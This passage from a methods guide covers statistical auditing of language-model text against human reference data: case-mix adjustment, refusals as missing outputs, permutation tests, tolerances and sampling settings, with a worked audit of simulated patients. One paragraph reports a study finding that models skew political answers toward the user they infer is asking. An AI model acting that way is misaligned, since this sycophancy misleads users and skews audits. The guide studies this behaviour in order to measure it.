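| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% |

Weighting alone was far worse than no adjustment. One likely reason is that the paper's formula divides by the number of texts rather than the total weight. If the weights averaged 0.6, a true rating of 60 would come out as 36. Dividing by the total weight prevents this error.

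The standard method estimated the density ratio and the chance that a rater finished the task separately, then divided the first by the second, which magnified the errors in both. The better method estimates the combined weight in one step. If every rater finishes, this weight is the density ratio, and the method finds it by choosing the function w that minimizes the average of w² over the rated texts minus twice the average of w over the target texts.

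A doubly robust estimate can't fix a lack of overlap. If no human text resembles some of the language model's prompts, the outcome model has to extrapolate to them, and there are no prediction errors on similar text to correct it with. Susmann and colleagues warn of serious bias when analysts extrapolate this way to patients a hospital never treats.

It also doesn't help if both parts lack the same information. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that an embedding leaves out some of what a text contains, and that facts about the writer may not be in the text at all. They show that the resulting bias is at most

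ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

σ measures the outcome model's errors, and ν² is the average squared weight. The other three factors describe how much the missing information would improve the predictions and the weights, and how closely those improvements are related. When the weights average 1, ν² equals the number of texts divided by the effective sample size. If 100 texts have an effective sample size of 12, ν is about 2.9, so missing information of the same relative strength could cause almost three times as much bias as it would with equal weights.

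Nobody can measure the missing information directly, but Lin and colleagues suggest using the available data to judge how strong its effect could be. An auditor can remove a known feature from both the weights and the outcome model and see how much the result changes. In the three-register example, leaving out register changes the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate from 1.13 to 2.06. An unrecorded factor half as important as register could therefore change the ratio by more than the 13% excess the audit reports.

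## Differences that should not be adjusted away

An auditor who adjusts for every recorded feature, to avoid leaving out an important one, can hide part of a model's bias, because the model itself causes some of the differences between its texts and human ones. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. For example, some studies of obesity and mortality control for diabetes, even though obesity kills partly by causing diabetes. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* cites a review that judged 34 of 97 studies "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

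Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the result stops changing. This doesn't prevent an auditor from adjusting away a difference that should be kept, because dividing by a consequence of the model's behavior also changes the result. The auditor has to know what caused each difference. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagrams below, "writer" means the model or a person, and the auditor is counting uses of a word.

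| Role | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | writer ← requested genre → word | People who want fiction are more likely to ask the model for it |
| Mediator | writer → chosen genre → word | Given a vague prompt, the model writes a story where most people would write a report |
| Selection effect | writer → text kept ← violent request → word | The model refuses violent requests, and the auditor drops the refusals |

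A good working rule is to adjust only for what was fixed before the model replied, which includes a genre the user requested but not one the model chose. This rule has exceptions. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) describes a dispute among statisticians about factors that precede the exposure but result from two hidden causes, one linked to the exposure and the other to the outcome. Adjusting for such a factor can create a false association, although the error was small in many realistic settings in earlier simulations.

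### Matching away a real distortion

Suppose people and a model respond to the same prompts asking for a short description of a town. The prompts don't mention style, but the model usually writes ornately and people usually write plainly.

| | Share of texts that are ornate | Ornate texts with the word | Plain texts with the word | All texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
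| Model | 80% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Ratio, model to human | | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |

The prompts are identical, so the ratio of 2.75 is a real distortion. If the auditor matches each of the model's texts with a human text in the same style, the ratio becomes 1, which hides the distortion. Kitagawa's decomposition would likewise attribute the whole 21-percentage-point difference to composition.

The arithmetic is the same as for a word that only looks overused because users request more fiction, so the table can't distinguish the two cases. The auditor has to find out whether the style came from users' requests or from the model.

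Over-adjustment can make a difference look larger as well as smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulate the effect of education on breast cancer. In the simulation, educated women smoke less, which lowers their risk, but other consequences of education raise it by more. Overall, education increases risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective effect of smoking less and leaves an apparent increase of 13 points.

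Matching on style can even reverse the direction of the difference. Suppose the model used the word half as often as people do in each style, in 20% of ornate texts and 2.5% of plain ones. Its overall rate would be 16.5%, still above the human rate of 12%. Readers would see the word 38% more often in the model's texts, but the ratio after matching would be 0.5, so the word would look heavily underused.

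The matched ratio is correct, but it shows only whether the model uses the word more than people who write in the same style. A developer might want to know this before deciding whether to correct the model's vocabulary or its style.

### When the model fills in what the user left out

When a user asks about "the president" without naming a country, the model is left to supply one. If it describes the US president and the auditor compares its answer only with human texts about US presidents, the auditor can't detect that the model assumed the country.

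Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured such assumptions. They gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models based 74.5% of their English answers on US rules and 53.3% of their Chinese answers on China's. Without that instruction, the English answers often stayed general or compared several countries. Whether 74.5% is too high depends on the reference distribution, which could be where people who ask such questions in English live. *LUCid* (2026) similarly found that most answers to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting.

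Models also infer who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put questions from three political tests to six models and varied only who the asker claimed to be. It concludes that the usual estimates of political bias partly reflect sycophancy toward the inferred user. Stating the asker's identity holds this inference fixed, which makes sense when auditing for a known group of users. To find out what an anonymous user would receive, the auditor should leave the identity out.

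In longer conversations, the model's first reply influences what the user writes next. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous questions with a simulated user who corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. On one set of factual questions, conversations averaged 1.9 turns by default and 4.2 with instructions to ask about ambiguities. The questions and their intended meanings were the same in both cases, so the model's behavior caused the extra user messages.

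A model's replies affect how long a conversation lasts and what the user writes next, so matching conversations on length or on the user's last message would remove this effect from the comparison. Replaying a user's old messages to a new model doesn't solve the problem, because the later messages respond to what the old model wrote. It is safer to match only on the first message and compare the whole conversations that follow.

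### Refusals and other missing outputs

Reinhart and colleagues began with two collections of 12,000 texts each, but refusals and very short outputs reduced them to 8,290 and 9,615. According to Reinhart, models sometimes refused to continue violent or sexually explicit texts. When one model refused a text, the researchers excluded it from the results for all six.

The human continuations of the dropped texts were removed too, so humans and models were compared on the same texts. But the results describe only texts that all six models would continue, and these are probably milder than the original 12,000. An auditor could check this by comparing the human continuations of the dropped and kept texts.

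The auditor can also calculate how much the missing outputs could matter. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's available outputs. If none of the 3,710 missing outputs had contained it, the share among all 12,000 would be 16%, and if all of them had, it would be 47%. Even 16% is far above any plausible human share, so the overuse of "tapestry" doesn't depend on the missing texts. Missing texts might, however, account for a small difference.

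Dropping refused requests from the model's texts but not from the human texts can create a false distortion. Suppose that one-fifth of requests call for a violent scene, and that people and the model both use "blood" 300 times per million words in violent scenes and 20 times elsewhere. The human rate is 76 per million. If the model refuses half of the violent requests, only 11% of its remaining texts are violent, and its rate falls to 51. The model would seem to underuse the word by a third, although its rates match the human rates both in violent scenes and elsewhere.

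Sometimes the bias is in the refusals themselves. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused. On questions about social situations, such as renting someone a room, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about what action to take, the figures were 58 and 33.

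Many bias audits filter out refusals before scoring the answers, so they would miss that Llama refused one group more often. Even when refusals were kept, none of the seven scoring tools in the study, which included word lists and language models acting as judges, identified the problem. Most of the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less badly treated.

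Small details of the filter also affect the results. The original filter missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Leaving them out would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates on the questions about actions from 1.76 to 1.15.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) shows how refusals can reverse a comparison. The study asked models how far to trust a person who reported the color of a chip drawn from an urn. The reports were identical, but in the most extreme case, a model declined to assess 46% of the reports from people described as Black and 9% of the reports from people described as white. When models did assess a report, they trusted people described as Black slightly more.

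A model that declines gives the report no weight, which is equivalent to a reliability of 0.5. If π is the share of reports the model declines and d is the average reliability it assigns to the rest, the overall reliability is

(1 − π)d + 0.5π.

Suppose that, among assessed reports, d is 0.72 for Black-described people and 0.70 for white-described people. The overall figures are then 0.62 and 0.68. An auditor who looked only at the assessed reports would find a small advantage for Black-described people, even though the model used their information least.

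A refusal can protect the group it concerns. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), every model complied with harmful prompts most often when the prompts concerned heterosexual people, so groups that drew more refusals were better protected. The paper reports full answers, partial refusals and complete refusals as shares of all responses, which keeps the refusals visible. As Kashif and colleagues recommend, an auditor should publish each group's refusal rate next to the results for the answers.

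### Features that are partly the user's choice and partly the model's

Suppose a user asks for "a vivid description of my town" and receives four ornate paragraphs. The user asked for some of the ornateness, and the model may have added the rest. Length, tone and topic also often depend on both the request and the model. So does a genre label if the person or program that assigned it read both the request and the reply.

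The model's users may want ornate writing more often than the people who commissioned the human texts, and without an adjustment the audit would count their taste as the model's bias. But the adjustment also removes any ornateness the model added. Smit and colleagues discuss the same dilemma in medicine, where researchers may have measured a confounder only after the exposure had changed it. Adjusting for it is worthwhile only if this removes more bias than it adds, and they urge extreme caution.

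Auditors can rarely tell which bias is larger, so they should report the result both with and without the adjustment. In the town example, the ratio is 2.75 without the adjustment and 1 with it. Suppose now that half of the model's prompts request an ornate style, and that people write ornately only when asked. People would then have used the word in 22.5% of their responses to the full set of the model's prompts. The model used it in 33%, so the correct ratio is 1.47, which is between the two reported ratios.

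Two reported ratios that are far apart show that the feature matters, but the correct ratio won't always be between them. If 90% of the prompts had requested ornate writing, people would have used the word in 36.5% of their responses, and the ratio would have been 0.90. The model would then have written less ornately than its users wanted.

If the auditor has the prompts, a better solution is to label each one by the style it requests, without looking at the reply, and then adjust only for these labels. Prompts that don't mention style should get their own label, and the auditor should compare them with human responses to equally open prompts.

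Researchers who study inequality already report several adjustments together, each relevant to a different policy question. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) estimates how the wage gap between Black and white men in the United States would change under different interventions. Giving both groups the same distribution of childhood socioeconomic status would reduce the gap by 26%, equalizing their test scores would reduce it by 66%, and doing both would reduce it by 74%. The separate reductions don't add up to the combined one because childhood circumstances affect test scores.

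### Decompositions that misattribute a difference

A decomposition can be wrong even when the auditor has chosen the right features. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that extend the Oaxaca–Blinder approach to nonlinear relationships. One method, functional ANOVA, splits a prediction into a constant, a part for each feature and parts for combinations of features. It centers each part to average zero in the population under study.

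The centering causes the problem. Suppose a word's rate is 5 + 2x for both people and the model, where x is the length of the prompt in hundreds of words. The human writers' prompts average 400 words and the model's average 600, so the average rates are 13 and 17. The difference of 4 is entirely due to the model's longer prompts.

| | Constant | Part for prompt length | Average of that part over the human prompts |
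|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 13 | 2x − 8 | 0 |
| Model output | 17 | 2x − 12 | −4 |
| Apparent rate effect | +4 | | −4 |

The two apparent rate effects cancel out, so the total rate effect is correctly zero. But an auditor who read them separately would wrongly conclude both that the model has a higher baseline and that it responds differently to prompt length. The paper shows that another popular method, accumulated local effects, can produce the same kind of error.

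Centering both sides on the same fixed distribution prevents the error. However, the fixed distribution may include combinations that never occur, such as a 2,000-word request for a haiku, and the fitted predictions for those combinations are unreliable. An auditor who does not use a common distribution should report only the total composition and rate effects.

### How strong an unmeasured difference would have to be

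After all of this, the two sides may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. A sensitivity analysis asks how large such a difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that some unrecorded kind of request, such as a request for a medieval setting, is s times as common on the model's side as on the human side, and that it multiplies the word's rate by g. The largest false ratio it can create is

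sg / (s + g − 1).

This maximum occurs when all of the model's prompts are of that kind. To explain an observed ratio R, s and g must make the expression at least as large as R. If s and g are equal, each must be at least

R + √(R(R − 1)),

which epidemiologists call the E-value. If one of them is smaller than this, the other must be larger, and neither can be less than R. For a ratio below 1, the auditor uses 1/R instead.

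In the three-register example, the indirect ratio was 1.13, which has an E-value of 1.5. A kind of request that is 1.5 times as common among the model's prompts and raises the word's rate by half could explain the whole excess. For comparison, fiction was 3 times as common on the model's side, and people used the word 4.9 times as often in fiction as in their other texts. An unrecorded feature as strong as that could produce a ratio of up to 2.1.

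The same calculation gives an E-value of about 310 for GPT-4o's use of "tapestry", which was 155 times the human rate. Since GPT-4o and the human writers were continuing the same texts, it is hard to imagine an unmeasured difference nearly that large.

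## Testing the difference and reporting it

After choosing a reference and adjusting for case mix, an auditor still has only samples, and two samples differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. Suppose a model and a group of people both pick at random from the same 50 equally likely names, and the auditor collects 100 picks from each side. Each name comes up twice per side on average, but one may come up four times on one side and once on the other. The total variation distance counts every gap as positive, so the gaps can't cancel. The expected distance between the two samples is about 0.38, although the true distance is 0.

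For K equally likely categories and n outputs on each side, the expected distance between identical distributions is roughly

√((K − 1) / (πn)).

For 50 names, this gives 0.12 with 1,000 choices per side and 0.04 with 10,000. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) describes the same square-root pattern for the error of a single sample, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

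Subtracting the distance expected when the two distributions are the same doesn't fix the estimate. Suppose the model chooses half of the names 2.4% of the time each and the other half 1.6%, while people choose all of them equally. The true distance is 0.1, but with 100 choices per side the expected estimate rises only from 0.38 to about 0.39. An auditor who subtracted 0.38 would, on average, report a distance of about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

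### Shuffled labels and the human–human floor

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce:

1. Calculate the distance between the model's outputs and the human ones.
2. Pool all the outputs and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between these groups, and repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one, and call this number N.

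The p-value is (1 + N)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and N is the number of shuffles whose distance matches or exceeds the real one. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses this formula to compare answers to puzzles. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, p is 0.013. Adding 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p can never be zero.

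A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large. To judge its size, the auditor can compare it with a human–human floor. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models predict how groups of Americans answered Pew surveys. They estimated the floor by splitting each group's real respondents into random halves and measuring the difference between the halves.

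| Characteristics that define the group | Human–human floor | GPT-4o-mini's distance from the group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 | 2.7 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 | 2.0 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 | 1.8 |

The model seems to do worse as the groups become more specific, but narrower groups have fewer respondents, so the noise floor rises too. The same noise made rare combinations of traits look especially hard to simulate. GPT-4o-mini's distance from Republican atheists was 0.277, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of that to the small number of real Republican atheists in the data. After they corrected for noise, the models did no worse on rare combinations than on common ones.

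A floor can also explain most of a large distance. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the labels that a group of models gave to speeches were 0.49 from the human labels, while two sets of human labels were 0.45 apart.

Splitting a sample makes the floor too high, as it did for Ilia and Aziz's next-word guesses. A simulator that matched a group's true distribution exactly would be about half as far from the full sample as the two halves are from each other. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares 124 real counselling conversations with 86 substitutes meant for public release, deals with a similar mismatch in sample size. It splits the real conversations into halves of 62, and also draws random groups of 86 and 124 from them so that the floor has the same sample sizes as the actual comparison.

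### PowerBench's chance range

Sampling noise affects any statistic that can't be negative, including the gap between the highest and lowest of several rates. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse more often in some languages than in others, using 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, each in eight languages. Even an unbiased model's refusal rates will differ between languages because of sampling noise, so the gap will be above zero.

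To find out how far above zero the range would be by chance, they shuffled a model's eight verdicts on each request among the languages. They recalculated the range after each of many shuffles and took the average as the model's chance range. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Observed range | Chance range |
|---|---|---|
| ling-3.0-flash | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 7.6 | 2.5 |
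| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Of 22 models, 20 had a range significantly larger than expected by chance. Gemma's range of 0.9 points was smaller than expected by chance, so it is not evidence of bias.

Shuffling within each request matters because models refuse some requests in almost every language and others in none. Shuffling verdicts across requests would have added this variation to the range expected by chance, which could have hidden real differences between languages.

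### Counting prompts, not outputs

Suppose an auditor samples 20 outputs for each of 50 prompts. The 1,000 outputs are not 1,000 independent cases. A prompt about weaving may produce the word "tapestry" nearly every time, and one about plumbing never. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives the standard formula for the resulting loss of precision, which statisticians call the design effect:

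1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, and the 1,000 outputs are worth about 149 independent ones. For a feature in half of the outputs, the margin of error is then 8 percentage points instead of 3.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent understated the uncertainty, giving a standard error only a third as large as treating the passages as independent.

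An auditor can avoid the mistake by resampling prompts. In each round, the computer draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all the outputs from each draw. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The free software library *evalci* (2026) includes this method, and Martorell and colleagues also use the method.

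More outputs per prompt help less than more prompts. If V is the variance between prompts, S is the average variance within a prompt, and the auditor samples K outputs for each of N prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

(V + S/K) / N.

In Miller's example, the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Sampling four outputs per prompt instead of one halves the variance, but even an unlimited number would cut it only by two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts always halves it. The auditor still needs many outputs per prompt to measure how much the model varies on a single prompt.

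The same mistake is common in studies of word frequency. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) points out that the usual tests treat a corpus as a random sample of words, although researchers sample texts. Under those tests, one Llama output that repeated "Deborah" 308 times would count as 308 separate pieces of evidence. If the auditor shuffles whole texts instead, all 308 repetitions stay in the same group in every shuffle, so the test correctly treats them as one odd text.

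Correcting for repetition tends to make small effects lose statistical significance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had a model answer 116 survey questions as people with up to 2,700 biographies. The effect of a person's ideology remained significant after the correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

These methods also need enough prompts. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrected standard errors. It reports that with only 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using standard confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred cases.

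### Many features at once

An auditor who tests all 67 of Biber's features at the 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if the model writes exactly like people. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

Two common corrections for multiple tests are Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false alarm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With m tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k results with the smallest p-values as significant.

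| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Only the first of these four results is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method is better if the auditor will publicly claim that a model has each distortion found, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for drawing up a list of words to investigate. With either method, the auditor has to correct for every feature tested, including those left out of the report.

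Permutation tests need more shuffles when there are many features. With 67 features, Holm's first threshold is 0.00075, but 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001, so no feature could pass. The auditor would need at least 1,339 shuffles.

### Setting a tolerance

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of human texts and 20.5% of a model's. With 1,000 independent texts on each side, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. With 100,000, p is about 0.005, although few readers would notice half a percentage point. Since no model writes exactly like people, the result of testing whether the difference is zero depends mostly on how much data the auditor collected.

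It is more useful to test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance. In the example, the 95% interval with 100,000 texts runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. If the tolerance is 2 points, the auditor can conclude that the difference is within it. With 1,000 texts, the interval runs from −3 to 4 points, so the auditor can't tell. An auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because someone who sets it afterwards can choose a value that gives almost any verdict.

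Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance into a test of whether a model has changed. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and software gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores so far, tries to give higher values to the old version's scores than to the new one's. The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth, and each prompt multiplies it by

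(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the old version's score, b′ is the new one's and ε is the tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any network of this kind could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and the test reports a change when it does. If the gap were 0.1 on every prompt and ε were 0.0038, this would take 33 prompts.

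The auditor can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the answer is clear. This shouldn't be done with an ordinary p-value, because checking it repeatedly would produce too many false alarms.

To choose ε, Richter and colleagues measured changes they were willing to accept. Changing only the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038. With ε set to that value and 4,000 samples per run, the test always detected five versions further trained on other tasks. For translation, they set ε to 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then almost always distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model after 100 samples.

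This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, but 0.0038 means little to a reader without the comparison it is based on. The test also needs a reliable score for the behavior being tested, and it isn't designed to find changes that appear only in rare situations.

Kernel two-sample tests don't need a score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) used one based on maximum mean discrepancy to check whether companies that host Llama models serve the model they advertise. The test compares only outputs from the same prompt and counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. With about ten outputs for each of 20 to 25 prompts, it typically detected a compressed, watermarked or otherwise altered model 77% of the time. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

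A test for exact equality is well suited to checking whether a service is running the model it is supposed to run. It is less useful for comparing a model with people, because the two nearly always differ. Counting matching positions would also be a poor measure for human writing, where one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. When auditors reach a model through another company, their results may describe an altered version of it.

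### Measurement errors that look like distortion

Suppose 10% of texts contain sarcasm, regardless of author or register. The auditor's classifier finds 90% of the sarcastic texts, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other texts in fiction and 2% in technical prose. The measured rate of sarcasm will be 18% in fiction and 10.8% in technical prose. If fiction makes up 20% of the human texts and 60% of the model's, with technical prose making up the rest, the overall rate will be 12.2% for the human texts and 15.1% for the model's. The model will falsely appear to produce sarcastic texts 24% more often than humans.

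Comparing within registers removes this error, but not one that depends on who wrote the text. Boggia's software, for example, was right far more often about model text than about human text. The auditor can have people label a random sample from each side of each register and estimate two error rates: the share of true cases that the classifier finds, s, and the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, f. The corrected rate is

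(measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For fiction this gives (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), which is 10%. The correction becomes unreliable when s and f are close, and the uncertainty in both should widen the confidence interval.

An easier check is to use a second classifier. Martorell and colleagues had one language model judge whether each answer was a refusal and a second model grade some of the same answers. The first found refusals in 16% of the English answers and the second in 12%. But when they compared refusals of power-grab requests across conditions, such as the user's nationality, the two judges agreed on the direction of the change in 71 of 75 cases. The choice of judge therefore affected the measured refusal rate much more than the direction of the differences between conditions.

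Technical failures can also resemble bias. Martorell and colleagues capped answers at 5,000 tokens, and 85% of one small model's Swahili answers reached that limit, often because the model repeated itself. They excluded this model and another with unusable Swahili from the language results.

Differences in tokenization can affect even a simple count. Suppose a word occurs 3 times per 1,000 words in both texts, but one tokenizer splits those 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500. The rates per 1,000 tokens are then 2.3 and 2.0, a 15% difference caused entirely by the tokenizers. Gao and colleagues compared models by character for this reason. For word counts, the auditor can run the same word-splitting program on both finished texts.

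### Rare words and sampling settings

Sampling settings can remove words that the model would otherwise have used. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether five open models could have produced each token in 5,261 human texts under common settings. Top-k sampling, unlike top-p, keeps the k most likely tokens whatever their total probability. The table shows the percentage of human tokens that each setting excluded.

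| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Content words accounted for most of the losses. The losses also differed by register, with top-k removing the most from Wikipedia and top-p the most from news. The choice of sampling setting could therefore create an apparent difference between registers.

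The share of human tokens lost was close to the share of probability that the setting removed. So on average, the models had given these tokens a total probability close to how often people used them, and the sampling rule then removed that probability. An auditor who saw only the outputs might blame the model's training instead. The five models are small or old, so newer ones may give different percentages. Also, a token that is impossible at one point in a text may be possible at another.

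In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) changed only the sampling rule for GPT-2, and its output went from containing no rare words to using them 1.27 times as often as people do. ELF, a model that generates all the words of a text at once, used rare words less often than people do at every available setting. This is much better evidence of a fault in the model than GPT-2's lack of rare words under one sampling rule.

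An auditor should therefore test the settings that users get, and repeat the test at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. If a distortion appears only in the first test, the settings caused it. The auditor should also check the software's defaults, because Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that these can add truncation nobody asked for. Miller explains that lowering the temperature to get more stable results is a mistake, unless the auditor wants to study the lower temperature. For example, a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" every time at 0.

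### What a report must state

A reader should be able to check each part of an audit without trusting the auditor.

| What to state | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| The question | See whether the reference can answer it. A claim about accuracy needs measurements of the world, not a collection of text. |
| The reference, its date and its sample size | Obtain the same version and recount a few features. Look for text written after ChatGPT's release. |
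| The prompts and their weights | Read a random selection, and recalculate the overall result from the weights. |
| The model version, provider, instructions and sampling settings | Rerun some of the prompts and test whether the new outputs differ from the published ones. |
| The adjustment variables | Ask of each one whether it was fixed before the model replied, and compare the results with and without it. |
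| Overlap | Look at the share of prompts with no human counterpart, the effective sample size and the texts with the largest weights. |
| The results for each stratum, with the numbers of prompts and outputs | Apply different weights and see whether the conclusion changes. |
| The result under at least one rival reference | See whether the verdict survives, and whether somebody who disagreed with the auditor would have chosen that rival. |

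The reference distribution needs a margin of error as much as the model's results do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that survey percentages depend on the effective sample size, the weighting, the wording of the question and when people answered it. An auditor who resamples only the model's outputs will make the comparison look more precise than it is.

Readers can't tell from a finished report whether the auditor set the tolerance in advance, or whether the auditor tested features and didn't report them. If the auditor publishes a dated plan before collecting the outputs, readers can check the report against it.

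The auditor's choice of what to release also limits what others can check. Martorell and colleagues plan to publish their requests, their code and the judge's verdict on every answer, but only 60 of the answers. A reader could recalculate every refusal rate, but would have to run the models again to check the judge's verdicts. An auditor may be unable to publish prompts from real users, but publishing each prompt's stratum, weight and result would still let readers redo the calculations. An outside reviewer could check the labels by reading a sample of the prompts in confidence.

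## A complete audit: simulated patients against health surveys

Language models can invent patients for medical students to diagnose or for developers to test software on. Surveys and disease studies record who real patients are, so an auditor can compare the invented patients with real ones. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out a simple audit of this kind in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 for short cases of 18 conditions, specifying a US population. Ten wordings of the request, each run 100 times, gave 1,000 cases per condition from each model, or 36,000 in all.

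For each condition, they subtracted a group's share of real patients from its share of the model's patients. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the result would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
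| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The racial mix differed significantly from the real one for all 18 conditions, which is unsurprising with 1,000 cases per condition. Docking and colleagues also set a tolerance of 20 points, and o3-mini exceeded it for at least one racial group in 14 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16. For gender, o3-mini exceeded it in 10 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 12.

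The design comes from *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 exceeded the same tolerance in 12 conditions for race and 12 for gender. The newer models, which reason before answering, therefore did no better overall. The earlier prompts didn't mention the United States, but this probably matters little, because Zack and colleagues found that naming the country hardly changed the patients GPT-4 generated. Both newer models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

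### Typical patients and random ones

A prompt that asks for one case may call for a typical patient rather than one drawn at random. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports women's actual share of cases for three diseases and repeats part of the test on an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct.

| Disease | Women's share of real patients | GPT-4's patients | OLMo's patients |
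|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 97% | Not reported |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% | 94% |
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 84% | 98% |

A model that makes every arthritis patient a woman picks the more likely sex each time. This causes little trouble for a teacher who wants one textbook case, but a teacher who collects 100 cases will have no men with the disease. The estimated size of the error also depends on old evidence, since the 66% comes from a study published in 1980.

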